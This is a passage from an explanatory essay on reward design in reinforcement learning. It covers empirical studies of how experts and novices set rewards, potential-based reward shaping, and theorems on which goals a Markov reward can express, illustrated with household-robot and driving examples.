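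Knox and colleagues then calculated, for each reward function, the number of kilometres per collision at which driving scores the same as staying parked. For example, if a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, the car breaks even at five successful trips per crash. If a full trip is 10 km and the crash comes halfway through the sixth, that is one collision every 55 km.

For comparison, they estimated the distance between collisions for several groups of American drivers. The most dangerous group was drunk 16–17-year-olds, whose figure they estimated roughly by assuming that alcohol multiplies a teenager's risk by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have given a higher reward for driving than for parking to a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

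One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without that paper, at least six of the remaining eight reward functions still favoured the crash. Knox and colleagues calculated all the returns without discounting, though nearly all the papers used a discount in training. The survey covers research papers up to 2021, and commercial cars may use quite different rewards. Still, the papers were published at good venues, and adding up the points for two imaginary drives would have revealed the problem in most cases.

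A reasonable objection to crash penalties in the thousands is that they can keep an agent from learning to drive. A beginner crashes constantly, so under a huge penalty it scores better by staying parked and may never get the practice it needs. On this view, designers deliberately choose a lenient penalty to keep the agent learning.

Knox and colleagues reply that no single lenient penalty can discourage crashes without discouraging driving throughout training. The right penalty depends on how well the agent currently drives, so it would have to rise as the agent improves, but what people want from a car does not change as the agent trains. The researchers suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or fixing the true penalty at the right level and training with a smaller one that gradually grows to match it. Their reply seems right about what the reward should represent,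 but it leaves the engineer with a second set of numbers to choose.

### Hints and loops

The smaller training penalty is an example of reward shaping, which means adding reward to guide learning rather than to measure the result. Of the 19 driving papers, 13 clearly used shaping and another two arguably did. Their reward functions encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles or steer straight. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

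Knox and colleagues studied eight of the shaped reward functions closely. None of the eight papers distinguished the true reward from the hints, and only one discussed the undesirable effects. In that paper, the racing cars did not take the best line round the track, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle.

A hint can do more harm than this if the agent can collect it repeatedly, like the robot in the previous section that kept reloading the same dish. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now scores 2 and a step back scores −1, so one of each earns 1 point and leaves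 the bicycle where it started. If later rewards aren't discounted, the bicycle can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of hint that cannot cause this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the hint it receives is

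F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains points for moving to a better state and loses them again for moving back. For the dishwasher, the potential could be the number of dishes in the rack. Without a discount, loading a dish would earn 1 point and taking it out would cost 1, so the loop would earn nothing.

The delivery robot from the first section shows what happens with a discount. Its trip took three steps with rewards of −1, −1 and 10, and with γ = 0.9 the return was 6.2. Suppose the designer assigns a potential of 0 to the charger, 2 to the first point along the way, 5 to the second and 0 to the finished delivery:

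| Step | Original reward | Hint | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |

Every step now has a positive reward, but the return is still 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.2. If the robot turns back after the first step, its second hint is 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. After discounting, that is −1.8, which cancels the 1.8 hint it received for setting out.

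The theorem says that this holds in general. With hints of this form, every policy that was best under the original reward is still best, and no new policy becomes best. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give a short proof. Adding up the discounted hints along a trajectory gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

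The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent starts. All policies with the same starting point therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their order does not change. If a task can end, the designer should give the final state a potential of 0, as in the delivery example. Otherwise the last term does not cancel, and the agent may have a reason to finish in one state rather than another.

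The theorem does not guarantee that the hints will help. According to Klassen, a good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from each state. In one of the 1999 experiments, the agent crossed a grid on which its moves succeeded 80% of the time and it lost 1 point per step, so the potential was the negative of the remaining distance divided by 0.8. Nobody has such a formula for a half-tidied kitchen. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit also depends on the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is and on the task's own rewards.

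The theorem also does not improve the original reward. If a breakage scores −50, adding a potential leaves the tolerance of 1 breakage in 6 unchanged. The theorem lets designers work on how to help the robot learn separately from what the owner wants, but they still have to work out what the owner wants. Many designers do not separate the two. None of the eight shaped driving papers used a recognised safe method, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its rewards, which a language model wrote, do not generally have the potential-based form either.

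### How experts choose the numbers

Most experts choose the numbers by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. Researchers also told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards for eight driving papers, and they had used trial and error for all eight.

To test how well this works, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. They had an hour to solve a small problem called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The grid was 6 by 6 squares for the first 12 participants and 4 by 4 for the others. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of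 steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple reward function was correct: 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added some shaping. When the food and water were in opposite corners, 53% of the participants had a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that its best policy did worse on the task metric than the best policy for the simple reward. The share with a valid reward function was 83% when the food and water were in adjacent corners.

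One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and thirst was worse than hunger. The resulting rewards were:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1 |

This seems a sensible description of how good each moment is, but the agent adds up the rewards over the whole run. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, eats ten times before thirst sets in, which is about average, and walks back. It earns 2.7 on the way out, 10 while eating and −9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 in 28 steps. If it had stayed by the water for that time and drunk whenever it became thirsty, it would have earned about 5. Most trips go worse, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the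 food. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the agent remains hungry.

Booth and colleagues identify this way of thinking as the main cause of the invalid rewards. They analyzed what participants said while working and found that 83% scored each situation by how good it looked, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The driving rewards fit the same pattern. A point for each step of fast driving and a loss of ten points for crashing look reasonable side by side, but ten steps of fast driving earn enough to cancel out a crash.

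The study also found that experts overfit their rewards, tuning them to one algorithm or its settings so that the rewards worked poorly with others. Booth and colleagues tested for this among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted the submitted reward as overfitted if a rejected one did much better with at least one algorithm. By this test, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 on the task metric over a full training run with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031.

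In a larger computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same problem, using discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. For each discount factor, they ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A designer who found the best reward for one discount factor would have learned almost nothing about which reward was best for the other.

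The overfitting result is less serious than the 53% figure. Participants could win a bonus for how well their reward, algorithm and settings worked together, so it made sense to fit the reward to the algorithm. Overfitting would matter more for a household robot whose maker replaced the learning algorithm every year but kept the old reward. The 53% figure is harder to excuse, because participants had only four numbers to choose and the task metric was known. Still, it comes from one small problem with a one-hour limit, and experts with more time might well notice an agent that only drinks.

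### Novices with goals and rewards

Trained people make these mistakes, so one might expect the robot's owner to do much worse, and to do better by describing the finished kitchen than by assigning points. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* and were surprised by the results.

The researchers recruited participants online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. In the main specification study, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, participants had to write an objective that would produce the behaviour they had seen, once as a goal and once as a reward. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding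 the suitcase. The researchers then computed the best behaviour for each reward and checked whether it matched the video.

The participants wrote correct rewards more often than correct goals. Their most common mistake with goals was to include facts from the middle of the video. They might list "the robot is holding the suitcase", for example, although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. Two follow-up studies suggest that this explains most of the difference. The first used new videos that highlighted when a fact stopped being true. The second used only the suitcase task and let people award points for facts alone, without actions:

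| Study by Rani and colleagues | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos highlighting facts that became false | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Points for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Another 15 people did the reverse task, reading a goal or a reward and picking the matching video out of three. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards.

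The novices handled rewards about as well as goals, but in the main study, writing a reward took about 1.8 times as long. Participants rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and 87% found goals easier to specify.

These results are good evidence that people without training can understand points. They are much weaker evidence that an owner could write a reward for a kitchen. The groups were small, and each task had only six or seven facts, which participants could see in a list, so nobody had to remember things like the vase. The tasks also involved no chance events, so nobody had to decide how many breakages a clean kitchen was worth. Rani and colleagues also note that their agents could not get stuck in loops. The study therefore removed most of the difficulties that led to the experts' mistakes, yet about half of the rewards in its main version were still wrong.

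### Comparing outcomes instead of choosing weights

Later studies have looked for ways to help designers. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty again but gave 11 practitioners an easier task. The practitioners saw 12 runs ranked from best to worst, then picked the better of two finished reward functions. With no other help, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance.

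The same people did far better when they also saw a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a person's. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of outcomes that both rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The driving example has four options, including the gamble with a 10% risk of crashing, and so six pairs. The reward of 10, 0 and −50 differs from most people's ranking only on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. With this score, the practitioners chose correctly 93% of the time, and with a chart as well, 95%. However, the ranking used to compute the score came from the task metric, so the score gave them a strong clue to the right answer.

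Choosing between two rewards is also much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The researchers supplied all the measurements needed, so the practitioners only had to weight them. Five saw only the returns that their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw the alignment score, and their agents landed there 63% of the time.

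With such small groups, the averages hide large differences between participants. The standard error for the unaided group was 20 percentage points, about the maximum for five people averaging 20%. This implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's hardly ever did. Participants with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

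Language models can also write reward functions, sometimes better than people can. *Text2Touch* (2025) reports that generated rewards for manipulating objects with a robot hand consistently beat a human-designed one, while using about a tenth as many variables. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a system that combined a language model with human feedback produced an acceptable racing agent in all ten attempts, and three of the ten beat GT Sophy, a champion-level agent from Sony. Without the human feedback, only three attempts produced an acceptable agent. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) similarly finds that the average generated reward fails, so designers have to generate many and pick the best. That works in a racing game, where lap times and collisions show which is best, but kitchen tasks have no comparable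 measure.

Language models seem to set weights poorly too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, and compared each result with a hidden true reward. For one of the insulin objectives, the model received a more detailed description than any real client could be expected to write, but its reward had an alignment score of only 0.21. When the researchers gave the model the same description but asked it to compare pairs of imagined outcomes, then fitted the weights to its answers, the score rose to 0.84. Comparisons did better for most objectives, but clearly worse in one traffic case.

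*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for people without expertise. The designer lists the objectives and asks why each one matters, which reduces avoiding tolls and saving fuel to the single objective of spending less money. The designer then picks measurable outcomes to represent the objectives, and software calculates the weights from the person's choices between pairs of imaginary results. The kitchen's owner might choose between a year with 300 clean runs and two breakages and a year with 100 clean runs and no breakages. Suppose a clean run is worth 10 points and a breakage loses X points. If the owner prefers the second year, then 3,000 − 2X is less than 1,000, so X must be more than 1,000. Each choice rules out a large share of the remaining weights, so the number of choices needed grows only slightly faster than the number of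 outcomes.

An owner can probably answer a question like that more reliably than they can name a penalty of 9,990. The procedure still depends on the owner giving consistent answers and on some weighted sum fitting them all.

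## Which goals a sum of numbers can express

There may be no rewards that fit the owner's answers, even if an engineer asks hundreds of careful questions. Much of reinforcement learning relies on the assumption that such rewards exist. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward.

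The hypothesis is that a suitable reward exists, not that designers can find it. Most of the failures so far, from the towel over the sink to the lenient crash penalties, happened because designers did not find it. But if the hypothesis were false for ordinary household goals, there would be no suitable reward for even the best designers to find.

### Ranking whole evenings

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories. A history is a record of everything the agent observed and did, in order, for example from the owner's departure to their return. Because chance affects the result, the owner must also have preferences between gambles, such as a half-tidy kitchen for certain and a 90% chance of a spotless one. The owner's ranking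 of possible evenings is the same for any kitchen, and the kitchen determines which of those evenings the robot can bring about.

Bowling and colleagues need five axioms. Four are classical, and come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

- Completeness: the owner can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is that they are equally good. Asked to choose between clean dishes with a broken vase and dirty dishes with an intact one, the owner may not reply that there is no comparing them.
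- Transitivity: an owner who prefers the letters in the drawer to the letters on the counter, and on the counter to in the bin, also prefers them in the drawer to in the bin.
- Independence: adding the same extra possibility to both sides changes nothing. If the owner prefers washed dishes to sorted letters, they still do when the robot has a 10% chance of a flat battery and of doing neither.
- Continuity: for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. The breakage penalties in the previous section relied on such a point.

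Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four conditions exactly when we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that whoever holds them always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Here the outcomes are histories.

An engineer can turn these utilities into rewards by setting the reward for each step to the change in utility it causes. If the evening was worth 6 before the robot dropped a glass and 4 afterwards, the reward for dropping the glass is −2. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole evening, so one version of the hypothesis already follows from the classical axioms.

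But a reward of this kind may depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose the robot puts bread on a wiped chopping board. That is fine unless the board held raw chicken an hour ago, and the board looks the same on camera either way. A Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the current step, so it must give the same score in both cases.

### The axiom about time

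To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, such as wiping the table, and let A and B be two ways the evening might continue. In terms of utility, written u, the axiom requires every step t to have a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

So wiping the table first may weaken the owner's preference for A over B, but it can never reverse that preference, and the proportion by which it weakens must be the same for every A and B.

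The paper states the axiom in terms of gambles, so that it does not presuppose any utilities. When γ(t) = 1, the owner has to be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First gamble | The robot wipes the table, then washes the dishes | The robot leaves the dishes |
| Second gamble | The robot wipes the table, then leaves the dishes | The robot washes the dishes |

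Both gambles offer a 50% chance of a clean table and a 50% chance of clean dishes. An owner expecting guests might still break the axiom by preferring the first, because a clean table is no use to them if the dishes are dirty.

The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ reproduce them, with the utility of a history given by

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

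The equation follows from the axiom. Let B be an evening that ends immediately, with a utility of 0. Then u(t, then A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A), and the reward r(t) is u(t). Applying the equation repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards. The researchers also provide the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

The discount in this theorem can differ from step to step. The owner's preferences determine it, so the designer can't choose it. The discount is 0 for a step after which nothing else matters and 1 for a step that leaves later events as important as before.

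Bowling and colleagues built on Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, who compared several limits on how far the past may affect what a person wants next. The stricter the limit, the less the designer has to write down:

| What earlier steps may change | What the designer has to specify |
| --- | --- |
| Anything (classical axioms only) | One number for every possible history |
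| How strongly the owner prefers A to B, but not which they prefer (memorylessness) | A reward and a multiplier for every step |
| Neither of these (additivity) | A reward for every step, to be added up without a discount |
| Nothing, because only the start and end states count (path-obliviousness) | One number for every state |

Unlike a discount, the multiplier can be greater than 1. For instance, a phone call from guests on their way might double the importance of clean dishes. Additivity rules this out, and Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to their own axiom with every discount equal to 1. Under path-obliviousness, the return is the change in a potential, the same form as the safe hints that Ng, Harada and Russell found. A robot with such a goal loses nothing by dropping the mixer on the way to the cabinet.

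### Two cups and two cupboards

Suppose the owner has two cups and two cupboards, and wants both cups in the same cupboard but does not mind which one. The robot puts the cups away one at a time. Its state includes which cup it is holding, but not where the first cup went, because the cupboard doors are shut.

This is a household version of a puzzle from Abel, Dabney and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies, and they ask whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Here, the rewards for the first cup are a (left) and b (right), and those for the second cup are c (left) and d (right). We can ignore discounting because it would only rescale c and d.

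| First cup | Second cup | Return | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Left | a + c | Yes |
| Right | Right | b + d | Yes |
| Left | Right | a + d | No |
| Right | Left | b + c | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two policies that split the cups. If both acceptable policies are optimal, each has the highest possible return, M, so the returns of the two split policies also add up to 2M. Neither split policy can have a return above M, so both must equal M. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes splitting the cups optimal too.

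Uneven rewards do not help. With a = 4, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 3, each acceptable policy scores 5, but putting the first cup on the left and the second on the right scores 7. Requiring only that both acceptable policies outscore both split ones does not help either. The two acceptable scores would then have to add up to more than the two split scores, but both pairs add up to a + b + c + d.

The engineer could reward the left cupboard and ignore the right. A robot that learned perfectly would then satisfy its owner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. But real robots seldom find the optimal policy, so Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly. With 1 point for each cup on the left, a robot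 that splits the cups scores 1 and a robot that puts both on the right scores 0, although the owner is happy only with the second robot.

The axiom about time rules out these preferences. The owner wants the second cup on the same side as the first, whichever side that is. So whichever side they would prefer for the second cup alone, putting the first cup on the other side reverses that preference, and the axiom does not allow reversals.

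Abel and colleagues also give an example in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The owner of a house that cannot catch fire might still want a robot that would call the fire brigade if it did. No reward distinguishes this robot from an otherwise identical one that would ignore the fire. Bowling and colleagues reply that the example violates their assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce, rather than any of their axioms.

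To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Owners' goals are probably less arbitrary than random sets of policies, so these results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises at home.

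### Adding memory to the state

The cupboard problem disappears if the state includes where the first cup went. The designer can then give 1 point for putting the second cup in the same cupboard as the first, so both acceptable policies score 1 and both split policies score 0. Bowling and colleagues make this reply to the original puzzle, citing a later paper by Abel and others.

The repair can need little memory. For any number of cups, the robot only has to keep track of whether the cups so far are all on the left, all on the right or already split. Researchers call a reward with a small memory of this kind a reward machine. A camera in each cupboard would also work, because the robot could see where it had put the cups. Much of a kitchen's past is visible in its present state, so the counterexample depends partly on the closed cupboard doors.

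Remembering everything is impractical. A robot that chooses between just two actions once a minute has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions in an hour, more than a billion billion. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable for an agent to learn rewards based on general histories.

The designer therefore has to decide in advance which facts about the past matter. These are obvious for the cups, but for the kitchen they include what has touched the chopping board, how long the milk has been out and whether the robot has already told the owner about the broken glass. The designer can overlook a relevant fact as easily as they overlooked the vase. The robot also needs access to the same memory to determine which action will earn the reward.

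*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the original puzzle without memory by using two rewards and setting a minimum for each. In the cup example, the first reward gives 1 point for putting the first cup on the right and 1 point for putting the second on the left. Keeping the cups together always scores 1, while splitting them scores 0 or 2. The second reward is the negative of the first, so requiring at least 1 on the first and at least −1 on the second leaves only the two acceptable policies.

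Miura proves that this approach works for any set of acceptable policies, as long as no policy acts at random and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one in the states they reach. It needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy, or 1,022 for ten cups, though a single threshold can often exclude many policies at once. The condition about randomness matters because a robot that tosses a coin for each cup averages 1 point and so meets both minimums, even though it splits the cups half the time. Unlike thresholds on averages, memory handles this case correctly.

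### Balance, limits and risk

Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of goal that people often have. The first involves several objectives, each with its own reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way as such a goal only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

Suppose the owner judges the robot by whichever job it neglects more, the dishes or the letters:

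| Policy | Dishes | Letters | Owner's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always does the dishes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always does the letters | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each evening | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The third policy, a coin toss between the first two, scores exactly halfway between them under any weighted sum, so it can never beat both. The owner is indifferent between the first two policies but prefers the third to either one, which violates independence.

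Limits on averages cause similar problems. Suppose the owner wants as many clean dishes as possible, with no more than one breakage every ten evenings on average. A careful robot washes four dishes an evening and breaks nothing. A hasty one washes eight but breaks two things every ten evenings, which is over the limit, so the owner prefers the careful robot. Now suppose that either robot would stay idle on half the evenings, chosen at random. The careful robot would average two dishes an evening, and the hasty one would average four with one breakage every ten evenings, which is within the limit. The owner now prefers the hasty robot, although both robots are idle equally often. Bowling and colleagues use an example like this to show that goals with limits on averages can break independence, and a related one to show that they can break continuity.

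An owner who noticed this reversal might well decide that they did not want a limit on the average after all. The axioms partly test whether a goal makes sense, so a goal that violates them does not necessarily count against using rewards.

Attitudes to risk are harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 points with one that has a 50% chance of earning 11 and otherwise earns nothing. If each point is a clean dish, the risky policy has the higher average, 5.5. But if the owner's satisfaction is the square root of the number of clean dishes, so that each extra dish matters less, the safe policy is worth 2.24 and the risky one 1.66 on average.

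For the total reward to equal the square root of the number of dishes washed, the robot would have to receive 1 for the first dish, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third, so the reward would depend on how many dishes it had already washed. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only in scale and zero point. So if one Markov reward produces a given return, no other Markov reward can produce that return's square root, its logarithm or any other standard risk-averse function of it.

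The owner in this example satisfies the classical axioms and breaks only the axiom about time, so adding a running count to the state fixes the problem. Here the dish rack already shows the count. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a particular environment can have a suitable reward, but argue that finding it takes detailed knowledge of that environment and that the reward would not work elsewhere.

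### Could the owner still undo this?

The third kind of goal concerns what is possible as well as what happens. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. The robot can follow this instruction without ever returning, as long as it is always able to.

An ordinary reward function depends only on the robot's state and action, so the same function cannot express an owner's instruction never to do anything the owner could not undo in every home. In one flat, the recycling sits in a box until Friday, so a letter dropped there by mistake is easy to recover. In the flat next door, the recycling falls down a chute into a compactor. A robot that drops a letter into the recycling is in the same state and takes the same action in both flats, so it must get the same reward, even though the instruction allows the action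 only in the first.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly. They also prove that no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the task's reference to what is possible makes no difference. An engineer building the reward for one flat would have to work out every state from which recovery is possible, then repeat the work for the next flat.

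This example breaks an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make separately from the five axioms, which is that a goal ranks histories without referring to the environment. The two flats can produce identical histories that the owner judges differently. The designer could add the chute to the state, but only if they had thought of chutes beforehand.

Abel and colleagues found that an ordinary task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. That is a problem for a general-purpose robot, which has to work in many homes. Skalse and Abate suggest that modal terms are a natural way to express the impact penalties discussed earlier.

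### Outcomes too bad to trade

Some owners would accept no risk of burning down the house, no matter how many dishes got cleaned. No finite penalty can express this preference. If a clean kitchen scores 10 and a fire scores −1,000,000, a robot will still clean when the risk of fire is below about 1 in 100,000, and a larger penalty only lowers the threshold.

An infinitely bad outcome violates the continuity axiom, because no break-even gamble exists, so a single number can't represent the preferences. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other classical axioms can be represented by a list of numbers in order of priority, where later numbers matter only when all the earlier ones are tied. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that two numbers are enough for one infinitely bad outcome. The first measures the probability of avoiding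 it, and the second is an ordinary utility for everything else. The paper extends this to sequences of steps, using a version of the memorylessness axiom.

As with ordinary rewards, goals of this kind have an optimal policy that never acts at random and works from every starting state, provided a condition similar to discounting holds. Goals with limits on averages can lack such a policy and may require random actions.

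The priority is very strict, however. If leaving every dish dirty for a year lowered the risk of fire by one in a trillion, the robot would have to leave them dirty. Shakerinava and colleagues say such objectives suit only cases where people cannot trade one thing for another, which may be less common in practice. Most owners, for example, accept some risk of fire by letting people cook on their gas hobs.

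### Other languages for goals

If a Markov reward cannot express a goal, the designer can use another formalism. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms and determines, for every pair, whether one can express every policy ranking the other can.

Linear temporal logic, for example, describes goals with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so a designer can require that the vase is always intact and the dishes are eventually clean. But each run either meets the condition or fails it, so designers cannot use it to rank a spotless kitchen above a half-tidy one, and a half-tidy one above an untouched one.

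A reward machine can rank all three, but it cannot reproduce some of the scores that temporal logic gives. Suppose a robot runs forever and the owner wants the vase never to break. A robot with any fixed daily chance of breaking it, however small, will eventually do so, so temporal logic scores it 0 and a perfect robot 1. A reward machine cannot reproduce this jump because its score can only change gradually as the policy changes. A third option, the long-run average reward, is unaffected by anything that happens only once, so breaking a vase in the first week would not lower the robot's score.

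A few formalisms in the comparison can express everything that the formalisms ranked below them can. The most obvious is a ranking of all the policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these general formalisms is practical to optimise, and conclude that no formalism is both dominant in what it can express and easy to use with current techniques. Their comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state and assumes a constant discount.

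More recent work has studied more kinds of goals without overturning the five-axiom theorem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the reward hypothesis, and argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different way. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences in a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. Some languages can express more goals, while others are easier to compute with, and Markov rewards suit the efficient step-by-step methods behind many learning algorithms. They also describe 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which the agent tracks a running total and can aim to keep it within a range, such as a household robot's weekly shopping budget. Abel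 and Ho leave open which axioms a goal ought to satisfy.

### Existence and practical difficulty

Goals that no reward can express explain only a small part of why rewards are hard to write. In the Hungry Thirsty experiment, many participants wrote invalid rewards even though a very simple Markov reward was correct. The engineer who forgot the vase could have expressed its value by adding one term to the reward.

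Proving that a reward exists can also be easy and of no practical use. A designer can make a chosen policy optimal by giving the robot 1 point whenever it does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. But anyone who could write this reward would already know how to tidy the kitchen in every situation and would not need reinforcement learning.

Two of the papers also give procedures for constructing a reward. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists. They tested one in a grid of 12 squares, where the agent slipped on 35% of its moves and had to avoid a fire. With the constructed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies, while the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. The algorithm needs a list of the acceptable policies and the effects of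 every action, both of which are easy to supply for a grid this small.

The procedure from Bowling and colleagues instead uses answers to questions about preferences, including the break-even points of gambles. The number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of possible steps, where a step is an observation together with an action. There can be a huge number of possible steps, since even a black-and-white camera with 100 pixels can produce more than 10³⁰ different images. A practical method therefore has to generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and the theorem doesn't show how to do that.

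The theorems are more useful for diagnosing why a reward fails. If a robot keeps splitting the cups, an engineer could spend months adjusting the four rewards without fixing the problem, and the proof shows that the state needs to change instead. Skalse and Abate make the general point that no ordinary reward can express some goals, however carefully it is designed. They leave open how much an owner would lose if the engineer used the closest ordinary reward anyway, and for many chores the loss may be small.

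All of these results take the owner's ranking of histories as given, but the engineer has to get that ranking from a person, who may not have one.

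## Wants that conflict, cannot be compared or are never stated

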